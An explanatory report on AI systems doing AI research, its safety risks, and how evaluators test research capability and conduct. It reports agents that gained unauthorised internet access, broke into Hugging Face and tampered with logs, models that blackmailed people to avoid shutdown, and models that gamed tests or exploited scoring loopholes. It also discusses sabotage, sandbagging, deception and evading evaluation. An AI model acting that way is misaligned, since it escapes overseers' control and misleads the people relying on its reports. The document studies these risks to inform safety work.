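# Which safety properties can be observed in AI systems that do AI research

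## What does it mean for an AI system to do AI research?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing what to study. The leading AI companies already use their models to write code for the next models, filter training data, grade other models' answers and run experiments. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that entered its codebase as of May 2026.

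Some researchers worry about automating AI research for two reasons, which *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) draws from a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. When machines do more of the research, people understand and control less of it. If the machines also speed it up, people have less time to notice problems and respond. But automation also lets testers observe how a model behaves when it runs experiments, including experiments on its own safety. A model that has never run an experiment offers little direct evidence of this.

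### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and gathering data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. It counts safety and security research as part of AI research, whereas Toner and colleagues count only work that makes AI systems more capable. The wider definition suits safety questions better, since much of the worry is about how a model would handle safety research.

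A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 illustrates these stages. The company asked a group of agents, which are programs in which a model acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor, to work on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This stands in for the future problem of people having to supervise systems more capable than they are. Researchers usually study it by training a strong model on a weak model's answers, some of them wrong. They then measure how much of the gap the strong model closes between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model gets when trained on correct answers. For example, if those two scores were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap. Anthropic reports that two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in about a week, while the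 agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Within that problem, the agents covered all four stages. They proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, shared findings with one another and tried again. Their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the 97% is a better measure of success on the rubric than of the finding's value.

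A model can take part in such a project to very different degrees. It assists when a person does the work and the model speeds up pieces of it. It executes when a person specifies the work and the model carries it out. It directs when the model itself settles what to do. For the supervision project, the differences would look roughly like this:

| Stage | The model assists | The model executes | The model directs |
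|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | Lists known training methods; a researcher picks one | Ranks a researcher's candidate methods by likely payoff | Decides that weak supervision is the problem to work on |
| Designing experiments | Finds bugs in a researcher's code | Writes the code and builds the dataset from a written plan | Works out which comparison would test the hypothesis |
| Running experiments | Explains an error message | Starts the runs, watches them and restarts any that crash | Stops a weak line of work and moves its computing power elsewhere |
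| Analysing results | Draws charts | Applies the agreed scoring and writes up the outcome | Judges whether the result is real and what to try next |

Models have progressed furthest on the engineering tasks in the table. One company employee at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Models have also helped with running experiments. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. There is less evidence on choosing ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an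 early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, and in some cases beat human experts, but this doesn't show that they can come up with good ideas themselves.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, proposes a finer scale. It breaks the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates the AI's role in each from 0 to 5. At level 2 the AI assists. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output. At level 5 it works autonomously, with little or no human involvement. Each rating applies to one task, so the same model can lead on debugging and contribute nothing to budget decisions. One group of tasks covers deciding what to work on, and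 a system that directed research would need high ratings on those tasks.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective. It also raises the more serious problem that future systems might make progress in ways very unlike human research, which a list based on human workflows would miss. A research-capable system is one that can carry out substantial AI research tasks with little human help. This is a matter of degree, so the label means little unless the tasks are specified. For now, Epoch AI's list is useful for specifying them.

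### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Suppose one of the agents in the supervision project had noticed a fault in the scoring rubric that would let it raise its score without solving anything. Finding the fault takes capability, but whether the agent then exploits it, ignores it or reports it to the researchers depends on its propensity. The researchers could not tell from a high score alone which of these the agent had done.

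A safety property is a feature of an AI system, or of the people and machines working together, that affects whether serious harm results. One example is an agent's tendency to report faults. Another is the chance that researchers will catch a fault the agent has exploited, which depends as much on their time, tools and expertise as on the model.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, so accidentally mislabeling data doesn't count. An agent is mildly misaligned if it pursues a high score at the expense of getting the finding right because its training rewarded scores. Some workshop participants feared that AI agents might use an automated research process to advance unwanted goals of their own, a worse scenario that Toner and colleagues describe as more speculative.

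That fear is mainly about the successor, a later AI system that an earlier one helps to design, train or test. A model can affect its successor just by filtering the successor's training data or grading its practice answers. Much of this work happens during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, often before any public release. The most capable models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A safety test run only at public release may therefore come after the model has already worked on its successor.

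### Speed, autonomy and recursive self-improvement

Discussions of AI research automation often conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: that AI speeds up research, that AI does research without help, and that AI improves itself recursively.

AI can speed up research while people stay in charge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express reported that human researchers remained in control and that much of the gain came from their use of models as research assistants.

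Autonomy does not guarantee faster research. A system could complete whole projects alone and barely change the pace of progress, because the projects were minor or because the company lacked the computing power to test the results at full scale. Steps that have not sped up can also limit the pace of the whole process, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. For example, once Claude was writing most of the code at Anthropic, human review of that code became a bottleneck.

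Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. In its full form, humans do none of the work. An agent that solved the supervision problem alone would be doing autonomous research, but it would contribute to recursive self-improvement only if its solution went into a later model and made that model a better researcher. Whether the process would speed up or gradually stop depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which forecasters try to model mathematically.

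Companies disagree on what the term covers. Some apply it to any use of AI feedback to improve a model and others only to fully autonomous improvement, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Anthropic takes the strict view and uses the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This definition doesn't require the successor to be better or the process to repeat, so a system that built one successor no better than itself would meet it.

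OpenAI uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) more loosely. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) presents OpenAI researchers' growing use of coding agents as "progress toward RSI" and keeps "full RSI" for the end point. OpenAI also has an RSI team. A job advertisement for it, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, describes the team's task as building systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct" research.

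Under the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago. As Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out in the Los Angeles Times, people have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. This definition is too broad to be very useful, because it would include a tool that completes lines of code. Under the strict definition, no company has reported achieving recursive self-improvement. A company can therefore announce "progress" on it and a critic can reply that it hasn't happened yet, even if they agree on the facts.

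### From Good's argument to the companies' plans

The idea of a self-improving machine is about as old as AI research. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would fall far behind (quoted in Toner et al.). Researchers now use the phrase for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

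Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that can design a better machine might make one that is only slightly better, or might need many slow and costly experiments to do it. Good also started from a machine that already beats people at everything, whereas companies are automating research one task at a time. With this approach, people and models share the work for a while, and people can watch how the models do it.

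Good's argument stayed outside the mainstream for decades. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces it through Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who developed it into a formal account of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the 2000s and 2010s. The idea is now part of company planning. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. In the terms of the table above, the system would move from executing research to directing it. OpenAI also admits that it does not yet know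 how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI".

Other companies differ in their eagerness. Anthropic says recursive self-improvement is avoidable, but warns that it could arrive before most institutions are ready. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of the year, and would by 2027 at the latest. The Los Angeles Times reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says he wants advanced systems with limits on their autonomy.

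As of late 2026, the best systems match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but are weaker at choosing which experiments are worth running. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, in Epoch AI's sense of "leads", and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. METR concluded in November that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

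## Why might some safety properties be invisible in weaker systems?

Since today's systems can do some kinds of AI research and not others, testers can watch some research behaviour directly and have to infer the rest. People disagree about how much they can infer. The pessimistic argument has three premises:

1. Some safety properties concern what a system does when it carries out AI research, or what happens around it as a result.
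2. A system that cannot do the research, or that nobody has asked to do it, does not show that behaviour.
3. What such a system shows instead is a poor guide to the missing behaviour.

If all three hold, nobody can establish whether stronger systems have these properties by testing weaker ones. Few people would dispute that some properties concern research conduct, such as whether an agent honestly reports a failed experiment. A simple chatbot that runs no experiments can't show this behaviour, but a system with some research ability may show some of it. People mostly disagree about how well weaker systems predict the behaviour of stronger ones.

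### Four reasons a property may be out of sight

Some safety properties can't be observed in a weaker system because it doesn't yet do the work they concern. A chatbot that only answers customers' questions has no successor to shape, so testers cannot observe how it would shape one. They can ask it, but its answer is only a prediction about its own behavior. They can observe the behavior itself once a company lets the model work on the next one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that automated AI development can carry code patches, tools and the software around a model from one version to the next. For example, an agent might write a testing script in March that skips failed cases, and the company might still be using that script in June to test a different model.

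In other cases the system lacks the skill the behavior requires. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model would sabotage an experiment in a way that reviewers would miss. A model that can barely write a working training script couldn't do this even if it were inclined to, so a hundred clean tests would reflect only its lack of skill. Low effort is also hard to detect, because when a weak model designs a poor experiment, testers can't tell whether it tried.

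A system may also have the skill but no opportunity to use it, or the stakes may be too low to matter. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that short benchmarks may miss what happens when a model has long-term goals, tools or conflicting instructions. An agent that spends a week on a project, with passwords and a large computing budget, has options it would not have in a ten-minute quiz.

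Finally, the property may belong to the whole organisation of people and machines. Suppose a reviewer checks ten of a model's code changes a day and catches nearly every serious fault. If the model starts to produce two hundred a day, the reviewer will miss more faults, even though the model behaves as before. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise to find problems. The property may also depend on the model's tools. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that evidence about a model's safety in conversation is not valid evidence about a research system that can run code and browse the web.

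Groups of agents can also behave in ways that a test of one agent would miss. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had roughly 1,200 internal agents work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

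These causes have different remedies. A company can often supply a missing object or opportunity by setting up a test, for example by letting a model train a small successor in a closed environment. A missing skill is harder to supply, because the company needs either a better model or some way to imitate one. To test a property of the organisation, the company has to test people and AI systems together, at roughly the workload it expects.

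### Karnofsky's lab mice

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wished that AI safety research were more like car safety research. He noted that engineers can crash test cars and drive them on quiet roads, and that the results give a fairly good idea of what will happen in traffic. If the engineers miss a fault, the result is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. He thought a successful test of an AI system would often be less reassuring.

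A system may have learned to hide its bad behaviour, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping while he won the Tour de France seven times. A system might also behave well only while people have power over it. Karnofsky compares this to King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he gave up his throne. Volkswagen programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Regulators could check the cars on real roads, but nobody should test an AI system by giving it a real chance to overpower humanity.

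Karnofsky argued that the AI systems of 2022 were not capable enough to deceive and manipulate their supervisors in the way he feared, and he wasn't sure that researchers could even train them to do it. He compared studying the problem with those systems to studying human medicine with only lab mice as subjects. Researchers could learn something this way, "but only up to a point". Even if they later made human-level systems safe, he thought far more capable ones might be as hard to prepare for as a first contact with extraterrestrials.

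In medicine, researchers can follow mouse studies with human trials. Karnofsky called the lab mice problem temporary because he expected AI researchers to get an equivalent of those trials. He thought some systems would show the dangerous behaviour by the time it mattered. But he worried that companies would by then be copying those systems and using them for all kinds of work, including AI research, which would leave little time to study them.

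He was right that the problem would ease, at least for crude deception. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) recalls that OpenAI's o1 model showed high rates of deception in tests, and that most early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Leike leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which could then study such behaviour directly and reduce it.

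A weak system can't carry out sophisticated deception, while a strong one may be able to hide it. Testers probably learn most from systems in between, which deceive people but do it badly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, describes the models of the time this way in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He writes that all the misaligned behaviour developers had produced by accident was easy to detect, partly because the models wrote out their misaligned reasoning openly.

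### Why Anthropic wanted to study advanced models

A company that accepts this reasoning has a motive to build the advanced systems it worries about. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that many of its most serious concerns "might only arise with near-human-level systems", and that researchers would struggle to make progress without such systems. It added that some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right.

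Anthropic acknowledged that safety research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. The conclusion that some of this research needs advanced models is also convenient for a company that sells them. That doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to ask which safety questions need the newest model and which a smaller one could answer.

According to the same document, the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. As a hypothetical example, suppose a weak model would pass a safety test 95% of the time if alignment (getting systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) is easy, and 90% of the time if it is hard. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy should raise that to only about 51% if the model passes, but lower it to 33% if the model fails. Early tests can therefore still provide evidence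 that alignment is hard, but passing them is weak evidence that it is easy unless weak systems would behave much differently in the two cases.

### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a stronger claim in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that researchers can test their methods only before AI becomes able to kill everyone, but that the methods have to work afterward, when a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

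In their example, someone is thinking of making a co-worker named Bob dictator of the country. One could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his position. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good conduct would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

Researchers could try to get around this by reading an AI's internal states, or by convincing it that it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that applying laboratory results to the real case would depend on an untested theory of how AI minds work. They compare the situation to Newtonian mechanics, which made very accurate predictions but fails near the speed of light. The only advance warnings were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit.

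This argument shows that nobody can run the decisive test safely, but not that a method that works before will fail afterwards. That depends on whether the two situations differ in ways that affect the system's behaviour, and engineers often move machines into new conditions successfully. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagrees that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it.

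Weaker systems could still give a partial warning. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects stronger rivals later, but adds that an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new situation.

For research automation, the argument applies to some properties much more than others. If a model fakes experimental results, its developer survives and can investigate, so people can still learn from most failures in research conduct. A model's influence on its successors is a harder case, because a research-capable system might help build the first system that people could not stop. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a successor to differ internally from the models that researchers had studied.

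### Does gradual progress solve the problem?

Optimists reply that the change from harmless chatbots to fully autonomous researchers will be gradual. Christiano expects AI systems to improve AI much as people do, by doing research, and to get better at it little by little, so developers can keep training and testing them along the way. Leike thinks this is what happened at Anthropic in 2025, when Claude went from writing little of the team's research code to writing almost all of it. The path to an automated alignment researcher "looks pretty continuous" to him, so he thinks the company can improve its safeguards as its models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, goes further in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, arguing that people can fail at alignment many times and recover, since progress has been so smooth that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive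 advantage.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on a careful version of this claim. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. This assumption allows sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump in one narrow skill would be acceptable, but a model that went from failing most tasks to reliably completing them would violate the assumption.

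Their evidence for continuity is fairly good. One analysis they cite predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. They also searched for tasks on which a model's score had jumped from chance to above 90%, and found only a few. They describe two, a set of maths word problems and a test of reasoning about past bets. In both cases, the jump came with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training computation.

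If this pattern holds, testers will usually meet a weak form of a research ability before the strong form, which counts against the claim that weaker systems show nothing. But testers may still not have enough time. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that expert-level automated research would cause a large jump in capabilities over a short calendar time, because the automation itself increases research effort. Suppose a model goes from debugging code to directing research in five steps. Testers would have two and a half years if each step took six months, but only ten weeks if each took two weeks. Toner and colleagues write that people may find it difficult to detect or rule out such a jump in advance.

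Shah and colleagues propose having AI do much of the safety work, so that this work speeds up along with everything else. This could help a lot, but only if people can trust the AI's work, and whether they can is one of the things they need to test.

Another gap in the reply is that the evidence for continuity is about capability, and a system's behaviour may change less smoothly. An agent's chance of altering a log undetected might rise steadily from 5% to 60%, while the agent leaves the log alone until the attempt seems worth the risk. Testers would then see skill rise gradually but behaviour change suddenly. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be especially likely once systems become more powerful than humans, because the systems will have many more options, including ways to hide their actions. Even Leike says that alignment researchers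 are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce.

### Planting the flaw early

Researchers can study a flaw before it appears on its own by building a model organism, a model to which they deliberately give that flaw. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compared this to mouse studies in which scientists recreate a disease in the laboratory. In 2022, Karnofsky asked for more such work. When Hubinger and colleagues proposed it as a research programme in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), they wrote that the field had almost no strong evidence of AI systems actively tricking their operators.

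The main attraction of model organisms is that researchers know whether the flaw is present. With natural misalignment, they often don't know this and can't easily rule out other causes, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains. One of the paper's model organisms learned from examples in which users gave correct answers and the model confirmed them. The experimenters could then check whether it would also confirm wrong answers, and whether further training reduced or increased this flattery.

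Model organisms can show that a flaw is possible and test whether a detection method finds it. They provide much less evidence about how often the flaw arises in ordinary training. Training a flaw into a model also doesn't give it skills it lacks. If researchers train a tendency to sabotage experiments into a model that can hardly run one, the sabotage will be clumsy enough for any competent reviewer to catch.

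Planting a hidden rule can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 publicly available model organisms, all small models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models scored about 86% of what the original model did on conversational quality, but only about 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. The researchers then planted the same rules with a different training method and recovered much of the loss.

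This damage can distort what researchers learn about their tools. Wang and colleagues tested the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words. Its ability to reveal the hidden rule improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Someone who used only the damaged models could have underestimated the technique. Other training methods left obvious traces inside the model, which could make a technique look better than it is.

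Hubinger still sees model organisms as one of the best ways to prepare for problems that have not yet appeared. He is most concerned about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which could reward a model for gathering money and influence. In late 2025 he thought developers had done little of this training, but that researchers could probably already build model organisms of it.

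### Staging an opportunity

When a model has a skill but no opportunity to misuse it, testers can create an opportunity. Anthropic does this with automated audits, which Leike calls the company's best measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. An auditing agent puts the model in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave, and then another model judges what happened.

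Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI dumb enough to fall for a fake weapon is not the AI that people need to worry about. They argue that being told about an escape route is very different from building one and understanding it in detail. This objection is strong against simulated takeovers but weaker against tests of research conduct, which can include a real dataset and a real training run. A model that falsifies results in such a test has committed the misconduct the testers were looking for, although at a small scale and with little at stake.

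The model may also recognise the test (evaluation awareness) and behave better because of it. Experts differ on how much this matters. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed training data that had made its Opus 4.5 model much more aware of tests. The final model was less aware and also less misaligned, and he guesses that awareness explains only a minor part of the recent improvement. Hubinger is more worried, because models are getting better at spotting tests. He suggests testing them on records of how a company's own researchers use AI. A capable model might eventually recognise these tests too, because the records describe past work, but they would be harder to tell from real use.

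### Extrapolating from past models

Testers can also measure a property in successive models and project the trend forward. The 2025 trends were encouraging. Leike reports that Anthropic's September model behaved much better in audits than its May models, and its November model better still. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

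Extrapolation from one model to the next works best when a test measures the same thing in both. If testers can read a model's code and see whether it cheated, a falling rate of cheating is good evidence. It is weaker evidence if developers have trained the model against the faults that the test detects, since the remaining faults may be harder to see. By September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues were reporting that recent generations of systems had become harder to oversee.

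The type of misalignment may also change. Hubinger suspects that earlier models' over-the-top blackmail came from imitating AI characters in fiction. A more capable model might do better by imitating how it thinks a real superintelligence would behave. A falling rate of blackmail wouldn't be much evidence about that behavior, which has no trend to extrapolate because it doesn't exist yet.

### Sorting the properties

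The table sorts ten properties by how much testers can learn from systems that cannot yet do substantial AI research.

| Property | When testers can see it | What weaker systems show | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Visible earlier | Whether a chatbot refuses, even when testers try to trick it | Whether it still refuses when it has powerful tools |
| Gaming of scores | Visible earlier | Cheating on coding tests | Subtler cheating on open-ended projects |
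| Honest reporting of results | Partly visible earlier | Whether an agent admits that it failed a small task | Honesty about long projects that nobody has time to repeat |
| Staying within permitted access | Partly visible earlier | Attempts to leave a test environment | Use of a company's real passwords and computing power |
| Conduct of many agents together | Partly visible earlier | Coordination on shorter tasks | Coordination across a whole research programme |
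| Judgement on uncheckable questions | Partly visible earlier | Bias in forecasts and advice | Judgement about large bodies of research |
| Oversight capacity | Partly visible earlier | How many planted errors reviewers catch now | How many they catch when AI produces far more work |
| Effort on safety research | Needs research ability | Very little, since low effort looks like low skill | Whether the model does its best |
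| Concealed research sabotage | Needs research ability | Clumsy attempts | Sabotage that experts would miss |
| Deliberate shaping of successors | Needs research ability | Stated intentions and effects on small models | Choices made while building a capable successor |

Refusals are the easiest safety property to observe in weaker systems, because ordinary chatbots receive harmful requests all the time and developers employ red teams, people who attack the safeguards to find their weaknesses. Models also gamed scores well before they could run research projects. Leike says that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, "loves hacking test cases".

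Where to place judgement is more debatable. There is already some evidence of bias in ordinary chatbots, which the researcher Owain Evans discusses in an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic. It didn't do this for Google or OpenAI. Testers could find this bias by changing one detail of a question, without knowing the right answer.

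People would find it much harder to check a judgement about whether thousands of experiments show that a new model is safe than to check a single answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI research agents could produce catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if none of them tried to sabotage the work. One reason is that the agents could generate a huge body of evidence whose errors are connected in ways that people fail to notice. Tests of single answers would not reveal these connections.

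As models have learned to do parts of safety research, it has become easier to study how much effort they make and whether they secretly sabotage their work. Testers can now give a model a real research task and compare its work with what it can do in other settings. The results apply most directly to tasks about as difficult as the one tested.

### Early tests and late tests

A good result from an early test may mislead testers, because the system may lack the skill or opportunity to show the behaviour. But if they wait for a system that can show it, the test itself may be dangerous. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) points out that AI systems can cause harm during an evaluation, even to organisations with no connection to the model. Testers sometimes relax safeguards that would suppress the behaviour they want to observe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on an evaluation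 at the time.

By the time of a late test, the company may also already depend on the model. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that research-capable systems would be the first to carry out "load-bearing" alignment projects autonomously. If those systems are misaligned, the company might distrust them and lose the help of its best tools, or trust them and fail to notice that they are damaging the safety work.

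Shah and colleagues accept that developers must prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that require them. For many of the properties in the table, the best time to test is soon after a model gains the relevant skill and before its developer relies on that skill. To find that time, testers need to know what research the model can already do.

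## How do evaluators find out whether a system can do AI research?

Testers need capability results to interpret a safety result, whether or not it shows a problem. Suppose a company asks a model to build a filter that catches dangerous requests, and the filter works badly. If the model builds good spam filters nine times out of ten, the company should ask why this one failed. If it manages a good spam filter only one time in ten, the failure is unsurprising and is almost no evidence about the model's motives.

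Evaluators also use capability tests to decide how much to worry about a model. When METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it focused on capability because it considered this the more important limit on the risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

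The available tests range from tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score to open questions that only an expert can grade. Tests with fixed goals take few resources to run and are easy to repeat. Open questions are closer to what researchers do, but they take more resources, so evaluators can use only a few of them.

### Tasks with a fixed goal

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, consists of seven research-engineering problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip (GPU). METR gave the problems to both AI agents and human experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but the experts made better use of extra time.

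PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can replicate the results of 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent at launch scored about 21%. CORE-Bench is easier because agents get the code and data and only have to rerun the code. According to Anthropic, AI systems reproduced about 20% of the results in CORE-Bench in 2024 and almost all of them fifteen months later.

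PostTrainBench, from 2026, is closer to the daily work of an AI company. An agent receives a small language model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training to make it useful. The agent has ten hours on one GPU to improve the model's score on a benchmark. It can choose the training method and data, but it may not train on the test questions, alter the grading or swap in a different model. In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports that scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months. The best agents later reached 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions of the models that people had tuned, according to *AI R&D Automation*, a summary of another of Clark's essays. This comparison favours the people, who weren't limited to ten hours on one GPU.

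Anthropic runs its own test whenever it releases a model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

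The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold result doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster. If the code wastes 98% of its running time, removing the waste makes it 50 times faster, but the same model might barely achieve a 5% speedup on code that experts had already tuned. Anthropic puts more weight on how models compare with each other, and with a person, on the same code.

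Public contests are a harder test because people have already found the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a set level of prediction error as fast as they can on eight GPUs. In mid-2025, AI agents struggled to reproduce improvements that people had already made, even with detailed hints. By April 2026, AI agents had made four of the recent contributions to the contest, according to METR (2026). The AI company Prime Intellect ran the task without internet access and found that models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of its runs produced a fundamentally new method.

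A similar contest uses CIFAR, a set of small images that a model learns to classify. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by cutting training from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. This is a real improvement, but it only requires adjusting one setting. Claude Fable 5 made more substantial changes, though it also exploited loopholes in the scoring.

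Evaluators can close some loopholes in advance. In one task from Vals AI's *RSI Index*, an agent has 24 hours on one GPU to compress a dataset as much as possible. An agent could cheat by hiding data inside its decompression program, so Vals AI counts the program's size as well. It also reruns each submission in a clean environment and checks that the program restores every byte. At a cost of $443, Claude Fable 5.2 compressed the data to 1.2505 bits per byte, slightly worse than the 1.2435 that an existing specialised compressor achieves.

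In all of these tests, people choose the goal and decide how to measure success. METR (2026) also points out that research benchmarks often use toy problems unlike the work at leading companies, and compare agents with weak human baselines. Even on ordinary software, an automatic score can overstate the quality of the work. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs and pass if their changes satisfy the project's own tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes that recent agents wrote.

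### Measuring tasks by human time

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so METR converts success on many tasks into a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks to record their times.

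METR then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length. One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and b is 1, it has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

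The horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

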